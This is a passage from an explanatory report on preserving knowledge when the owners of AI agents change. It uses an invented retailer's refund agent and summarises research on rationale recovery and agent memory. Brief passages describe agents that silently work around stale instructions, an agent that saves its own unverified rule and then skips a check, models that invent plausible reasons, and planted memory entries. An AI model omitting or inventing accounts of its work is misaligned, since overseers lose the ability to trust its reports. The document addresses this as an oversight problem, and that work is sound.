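The main objection to keeping these records is that they go out of date and people trust them anyway. Suppose the retailer changes its numbering so that order numbers for outside sellers' goods begin with 8 instead of 7. The prompt still requires a photograph for numbers beginning with 7, and the recorded reason is still that these are outside sellers' goods. Ruth finds the reason sensible and keeps the rule without checking further. Without an explanation, she might have asked somebody and discovered the mistake.

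Outdated reasons could become common. About 1% of the correct file paths in instruction files went out of date each month. If reasons did so at the same rate, about a fifth of them would be wrong after two years without updates. The hospital studies also partly support the objection. Handovers became more complete at all nine hospitals in the 2014 study, including the three where errors didn't clearly fall, so a complete form is poor evidence that anyone is safer.

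Ruth would still be worse off with no record, since she would have to guess about every line. But the objection is a good reason to keep records short and to write each reason so that someone can prove it wrong. A team that has time to recheck 30 entries a quarter shouldn't keep 300. A reason like "Needed for outside sellers" is hard to check, but someone could check "Outside sellers' order numbers begin with 7 (order system, seller list, checked 3 November 2029)" in two minutes.

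Programs can do part of the checking, and they can do it every night.

| Part of the record | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether she still works in that job | Whether she understands the agent |
| Dependencies | Which systems recently read the agent's output | Who would suffer if it stopped |
| Instructions | Whether every line of the prompt has an entry with the same wording | Whether the reason still holds |
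| Permissions | Whether the recorded limit matches the real one | Whether the limit is still sensible |
| Tests | Whether the agent passes | Whether the expected answers are still right |
| Stop procedure | Whether it works on a copy | When to use it |
| Review date | Whether it has passed | Whether anyone really did the review |

A record's format doesn't show whether its content is true. In another part of Gao and colleagues' study, participants used agents to prepare 45 sets of review documents. All 45 described the state of the change correctly, but only 41 passed the strict check of their structure. Accepting a false record because its format is perfect is more dangerous than rejecting a true one, and a format check can't prevent it.

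### A handover record for the refund agent

Suppose Tomasz had completed the following record in his last week, in November 2029, from notes Ines had left him. Velmont is an invented name for the retailer's payment provider at the time.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid refunds of up to €180 within a day. Pass everything else to a person. |
| Owner | The head of payments, until a successor passes the takeover test. Deputy: the support team leader. |
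| What the agent depends on | The order database, Velmont, the returns policy and the 2028 model. |
| Who depends on the agent | The warehouse reads its case notes every Monday to plan restocking. The accounts team uses them at the end of each quarter. |
| Known failures | On 14 June 2027 Velmont posted several hundred refunds twice. The agent sometimes accepts a photograph of the box as proof of damage to the goods. |
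| How to stop it | Switch off the refund tool and ask Velmont to cancel the agent's key. List refunds that the agent sent but Velmont hasn't confirmed, and don't pay these by hand until Velmont replies. Tell the warehouse. Anyone on the payments rota may do this without asking. Only the platform administrator can restart the agent. |
| Open doubts | How generous should the agent be when a parcel arrives a day or two late? Ines decided case by case. Why does Halden Outdoor count as verified? |
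| Next review | 1 March 2030, or earlier if the payment provider, the model or the sellers' contracts change. |

The second part covers the eight lines of the configuration.

| | Line | Reason | Test | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund returns within 30 days | Published returns policy | Returns on day 30 and day 31 | The policy changes |
| 2 | Pay only to the original card | Thieves could send refunds to their own cards | A customer asks for another card | The fraud team asks for a change |
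| 3 | No payments from 23:45 to 00:30 | Velmont closes its books at midnight (see 14 June 2027) | A request at 23:50 joins the queue | The retailer leaves Velmont |
| 4 | Photograph if the order number begins with 7 | Outside sellers repay the retailer only if they get a photograph of the damage | A damaged item, number beginning with 7, no photograph | Contracts or order numbers change |
| 5 | Limit of €180 | The fraud insurance excludes larger refunds that no person has checked | A request for €181 goes to a person | The insurance comes up for renewal |
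| 6 | Stay on the 2028 model | The 2029 model put a sentence before the amount, and the payment system rejected it | 50 ordinary refunds, each giving only a number | The vendor announces a retirement date |
| 7 | Halden Outdoor counts as verified | Unknown. The agent saved this itself | None | Now |
| 8 | Alert above 40 refunds an hour | Twice the busiest hour of 2028, leaving out Christmas | 41 test refunds in an hour | January, every year |

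Ruth arrived in March 2030. Nobody had done the review due that month, so she started with whatever had changed since November.

**Ruth can delete the midnight rule.** The retailer left Velmont in January, so the recorded reason no longer applies. The new provider could have the same weakness, so Ruth first asks when it closes its books, sends refunds through its test system around that time, and confirms that each one posts once. She then deletes line 3 and replaces the old test, which expected the agent to queue the payment, with one that checks that no customer receives the same refund twice. The new test protects against the original failure whichever provider the retailer uses. She marks the entry as retired, with the date and her name, and compares the refunds with the bank's postings each morning for the first week.

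**The photograph rule has to stay.** Ruth confirms that the order system still gives outside sellers numbers beginning with 7 and that their contracts still require a photograph. When she runs the test on a copy of the agent without line 4, it issues the refund immediately without requiring a photograph. If the retailer makes 30 such refunds a month at an average of €60, deleting the line could cost it €1,800 a month.

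The entry for line 7 says "unknown", so Ruth doesn't waste a day searching for a reason nobody ever had. She sends Halden's requests to a person until the account manager can say whether anyone verified these customers.

### A test for the successor

Ruth might have read every entry and still be unable to run the agent. A proposed test, which nobody has tried on real teams, would check whether she can. Tomasz writes the tasks and answers before he leaves, so the examiner doesn't need to know the agent. Ruth does the tasks on a copy of the agent that can't pay real money. She may use the record, but nobody may help her.

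| Task | Ruth passes if |
|---|---|
| Explain what the agent is for and who would notice if it stopped tonight | She names the purpose, the customers, the warehouse and the accounts team |
| Judge six proposed changes as safe, unsafe or impossible to tell | She gets all six right and gives the correct reasons |
| Find a fault that isn't in the record, such as refunds of delivery fees the retailer should keep | She describes it within an hour and shows a case as evidence |
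| Stop the agent while some refunds are only half finished | No payment leaves after ten minutes, and no customer gets paid twice |

At least one of the six changes should be impossible to judge from the record, because a successor who is confident about everything is dangerous. Someone guessing at random would get all six right about once in 729 attempts, and requiring reasons makes passing by luck even less likely.

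Ruth has to pass all four tasks, because an average would let a good explanation make up for failing to stop the payments. If she fails any of them, the head of payments remains the owner, and the agent may only propose refunds for a person to approve until Ruth passes a new version of the test. Whatever she had to guess goes into the record. She takes the test again six months later, with a different fault.

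## Whether AI systems can preserve or rebuild the missing knowledge

Tomasz might have needed most of a week to write the handover record for the refund agent. A language model could draft one in minutes from the company's tickets, chat messages and change history, and Ruth could ask it questions at any hour after he left. If models do this well, teams could recover much of the knowledge they now lose. Researchers have tested parts of the idea, mostly on conventional software. The evidence from AI agents is about the memory and rules they carry from one session or team to the next.

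### The case that the problem will shrink

Some knowledge that seems lost is only scattered. When the developers of OkHttp, a library that apps use to fetch data from the web, removed support for a network feature, their commit message didn't explain why. The reason was in the bug reports, which showed that the feature could crash apps on Android 4.4. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 63 changes in five Java projects, including this one. For 34 of them, they found a statement of why the change was needed, mostly outside the commit message. Finding and summarising the rationale by hand took about 83 hours.

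Their tool, Argus, uses a language model to search the messages, bug reports, reviews and code comments linked to a change. In a test on 50 changes, it found 93.2% of the sentences that people had marked as stating a goal, a need or a rejected alternative. Few successors have 83 hours to spare, so the tool is useful even if somebody has to check its results. In Chakrabarti's last experiment, comments that a model had reconstructed from old commits also helped another model prune instruction files.

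Models can also help record the reasons for decisions while people still know them. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a tool that drafts decision records from meeting transcripts. In a small trial with five real project meetings, the tool captured most of the decisions that experts had identified. *Context Matters* (Gupta and Feitosa, 2026), which used records from 750 code repositories, found that drafts improve substantially when the model sees earlier records, and that three to five are usually enough. If such a tool had processed the call on the night of the double payments, the reason for the midnight rule could have been recorded by the next morning.

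Models may even recover some tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations between maths tutors and primary-school pupils, each with an expert teacher's reply to the pupil's mistake, and asked it to work out how experts decide what to say. People who had never tutored maths then wrote their own replies using the model's guidance, guidance from interviews with four expert tutors, or no guidance.

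| Guidance for the novices | Average score compared with experts (10-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| From GPT-4o, without the conversations | 0.48 lower |
| From GPT-4o, with the conversations | 0.09 higher |

The experts' replies evidently contained something the interviews had missed. If the ticket system still shows how Ines handled late parcels, a model might extract her unwritten rules better than she could explain them.

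The gain came mainly from more caring replies, and the two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly in how useful they made the replies. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although the findings held with other models. The method needs many examples of an expert at work, so it suits common problems such as late parcels much better than a one-time double payment.

### What a model cannot look up

If nobody recorded a reason, a model has to infer it from what remains. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had three models reconstruct design documents for software projects from a map of how each program's parts depend on one another and files such as the README. An AI judge gave the best model's documents 4.3 out of 5 for consistency and 4.1 for clarity, but only 3.0 for correctness. The other two models scored 2.4 and 2.1 for correctness. Access to the full source code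 might have helped. But Sas and colleagues consider the original stakeholders' intent unrecoverable, so the judge could only check whether the code supported the model's version of it.

An agent also rebuilt 29 Python libraries, with and without the recovered requirements and architecture. With them, the new code was organised more like the original, but the share of hidden tests it passed rose only from 33.7% to 35.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

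Models do better when they can explore the code. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asked models 260 questions about 26 lesser-known repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model tested, scored 45.3 out of 50 on finding where the code defines or uses a name, and 41.4 on explaining the rationale for a design. Newer models would probably score higher. But the reference answers came from Claude Code and human annotators who had read the code, not from the original developers. A perfect score would show that an explanation fits the code, but the developers might have had a different reason.

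In one draft answer that the annotators corrected, the model gave a convincing but wrong explanation of why Hy, a programming language, generates needlessly clumsy code for some conditions. It attributed this to a "fundamental architectural decision" to put correctness before speed. The annotators found that Hy already had an optimisation for such cases, but another part of the program inadvertently bypassed it. A maintainer who believed the model would have left this mistake in place, thinking it was deliberate.

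The refund agent asks for photographs because the retailer needs them to reclaim money from outside sellers. A model that sees only the agent's prompt might explain that the photographs deter false damage claims. If Ruth recorded this plausible guess as fact, her successor might delete the rule after the retailer bought better fraud detection.

Models can easily generate sensible arguments of this kind. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five older models, including GPT-4, with human experts on 100 decisions. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched the experts', while another 64% to 69% were helpful points that the experts hadn't mentioned. Such points can help Ruth decide whether to keep a rule, but she can't learn from them why Ines wrote it.

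### Telling a recorded reason from a guess

By Sun and colleagues' counts, about 26 of the 50 test changes had no recorded need, but Argus supplied one anyway for nine of them. It usually mistook a real sentence, such as a description of a nearby problem, for the motive behind the change. Even with a link to a source, somebody still has to check that the source is about the right change.

With instructions written for o4-mini, two newer models wrongly applied a label more often than o4-mini did. GPT-5.2 made this error 224 times and Gemini 3 Flash 402 times, compared with 155 for o4-mini. Adapting the instructions to each model cut the newer models' errors to 146 and 339. Models probably guess partly because many evaluations reward a confident answer over an admission of ignorance, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

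The harm depends on how many of its reasons the team recorded. Suppose a model finds 90% of the recorded reasons and invents one for 35% of the instructions with no recorded reason, roughly as Argus did. The table shows what it would add to the record for a prompt with 100 instructions.

| Instructions with a recorded reason | Real reasons found | Invented reasons | Share of the new entries that are invented |
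|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50 | 16 | 24% |
| 25 | 23 | 26 | 54% |
| 10 | 9 | 32 | 78% |

With the same error rates, the model is much less reliable for a team that kept poor records, which is also the team most likely to need it.

A team can measure both rates before its expert leaves. Tomasz could choose 20 instructions, ten with reasons recorded in the company's files and ten with reasons only he knows. The model must give each reason with its source, or answer "not recorded". For the second ten, "not recorded" is the only correct answer, even if the model guesses the real reason. A model that invents reasons 35% of the time would have about a 1% chance of answering all ten correctly.

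Another check is to hide the document that contains a reason and ask the model again. If it gives the same explanation, it probably wasn't relying on the document. Lyu and colleagues similarly built their test by discarding questions that models could answer well without opening the repository.

A team can no longer run the first test once everyone who knew the answers has left. Companies that still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, already have this problem. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) points out that the usual ways of scoring AI-written documentation need a correct version for comparison, which these old systems lack.

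Labels can keep guesses apart from facts. *AgentModernize* (2026), a framework for replacing old software, marks each business rule as explicit in the source material or inferred from it, and adds a confidence rating. A handover record could similarly mark a reason as quoted from a source, inferred by a model, or confirmed by a named person. If someone drops the label, the next model will treat the guess as a recorded reason and accurately cite the file it came from, and neither test will reveal the mistake. Researchers still need to measure how often AI-written documentation adds errors to organisational memory, according to *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (2026).

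### An agent's memory of its own work

An agent that keeps notes between sessions could become a store of institutional knowledge. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of developing a simulation program with Claude Code, during which the code grew to 633,000 lines. The model can't take in the whole project at once, so the software periodically condenses the conversation. Helwig found that plans survived the condensing better than the reasons for them.

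Storing information did not ensure that the agent used it. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed in three sessions in a row, although its input included the relevant design documents each time. The proposals stopped after Helwig required the agent to consult an inventory first and added automatic warnings against rebuilding. He made both changes together, so he can't say which one worked.

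The memory system also needed repairs. Between 2 July and 30 August 2026, its scripts ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with 84 of the failures in the first three weeks. Most came from ordinary software faults, such as text in an unexpected encoding. A backup search model could never have worked because its output didn't fit the index, but this went unnoticed until Helwig investigated slow responses.

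An older version of the system warned about outdated claims on about four in five prompts that called for a decision or new work, and these warnings were rarely useful. After Helwig made the filter stricter, the system inserted notes from memory only three times in ten days of normal use. He judged all three relevant, but two accompanied automatic messages that required no decision.

Automatic capture produced a lot of material that wasn't worth keeping. The system collected 154 possible decisions and 186 failed approaches, but only 59 of the decisions and 47 of the failed approaches were kept after review. The agent usually did this review, and Helwig checked its work in batches.

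The evidence comes from one person's project with no comparison group, and the agent built much of the memory system and calculated the paper's figures. The failure counts show that the scripts ran reliably but don't show whether the memories were true. Helwig stayed throughout, so the project didn't show whether a new person could have taken over using the stored memories.

### Rules that remain when agents are replaced

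*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the agents themselves change. A team of agents develops software together, and members who keep running into a problem can propose a rule, such as a compulsory review of changes to shared code. The proposal includes a description of the problem and the evidence. Once the team adopts the rule, it belongs to the organisation and applies to whichever agent fills the role.

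Du and colleagues tested whether such rules outlast their authors by giving the rules to new agents working on new products. The new agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the system also built the rules into how it chose and checked the agents' actions. Readable text alone therefore provided more than half of the total gain.

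The experiment measured whether inherited rules help, but not whether new agents can recognise an obsolete one. Enforcing rules in software could make that problem worse. If software blocked all payments around midnight, Ruth's agent would follow the rule more reliably, but she still wouldn't know that the reason for it had gone. Relic lets teams revise and retire rules, and it keeps the history of retired ones. But the agents run this process themselves, and a retailer would want a person to approve rules about money.

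Who can inspect, correct and inherit a memory depends on where it is stored. Helwig keeps memories in a local database and text files, so he can read, edit and copy them. Relic separates shared rules from each agent's private memory. It erases the private memory when it replaces the agent, so a lesson that never became a shared rule may be lost.

Ruth needs similar control over the note that lists Halden Outdoor as verified. She should be able to see which conversation produced it and correct it without erasing the old version, and the agent shouldn't be able to reverse her correction on its own. Before choosing a vendor, the retailer should also check that it can export the agent's memory in a form that people and other models can read. Otherwise it could lose knowledge when it changes vendors, much as it did when Ines resigned. Sharing a memory across a team is also risky. Helwig warns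 that an attacker could plant a false entry that takes effect much later.

### When the agent explains itself

If Ruth asks the refund agent why it holds payments around midnight, it will probably give a fluent answer, but the model does not remember the night that led Ines to write the rule. It has the same prompt that Ruth can read, plus whatever is in its stored memory, so its explanation deserves no more trust than one from any other model given the same text.

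An error in that memory can also affect what the agent does and how it explains itself. If the note about Halden Outdoor is false, the agent will skip a check and cite the note as its justification, which can mislead Ruth even if the agent isn't being deceptive. Omissions can mislead her too, as with the coding agents described earlier that worked around stale instructions and usually didn't mention them. If Ruth's only account of the agent's purpose comes from the agent, she has no independent standard for judging it.

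She has three ways to check what it tells her.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent logs | What the agent did, and when | The reason, and anything the logs don't cover |
| A second model | Contradictions between the agent's account and other records | Mistakes that both models make |
| Human confirmation | A reason that nobody wrote down | Whatever the person has forgotten or never knew |

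Logs are the best evidence of what happened, if the agent can't edit them. The payment provider's list of refunds is a good example because the provider creates it without the agent's help. Relic's evaluators also keep audit records where the agents can't see them. A log of refunds could show Ruth that the agent paid no refunds between 23:45 and 00:30, but not why.

A second model can compare far more records than Ruth has time to read. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested models that checked code against a project's recorded decisions. The two strongest were right in more than 90% of the cases checked by hand. But all the models were better at confirming that code complied than at detecting violations, which matter more to an overseer. Two models that read the same prompt may also make the same guess, so their agreement is weak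 evidence that they are right. The second model should work from different evidence, such as the sellers' contracts, without seeing the first model's explanation.

Only a person who remembers can supply a reason that left no trace in the records. Software can help find that person. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested an agent that questioned employees in simulated companies to piece together scattered information. The agent recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the original source. Real employees are busier and more forgetful than simulated ones, and they may agree with an explanation just because it sounds right. Ruth should therefore ask Ines an open question before showing her the model's draft. If Ines has only ten minutes, Ruth should spend them on the rules the model found no source for, starting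 with those that could cost the retailer money.
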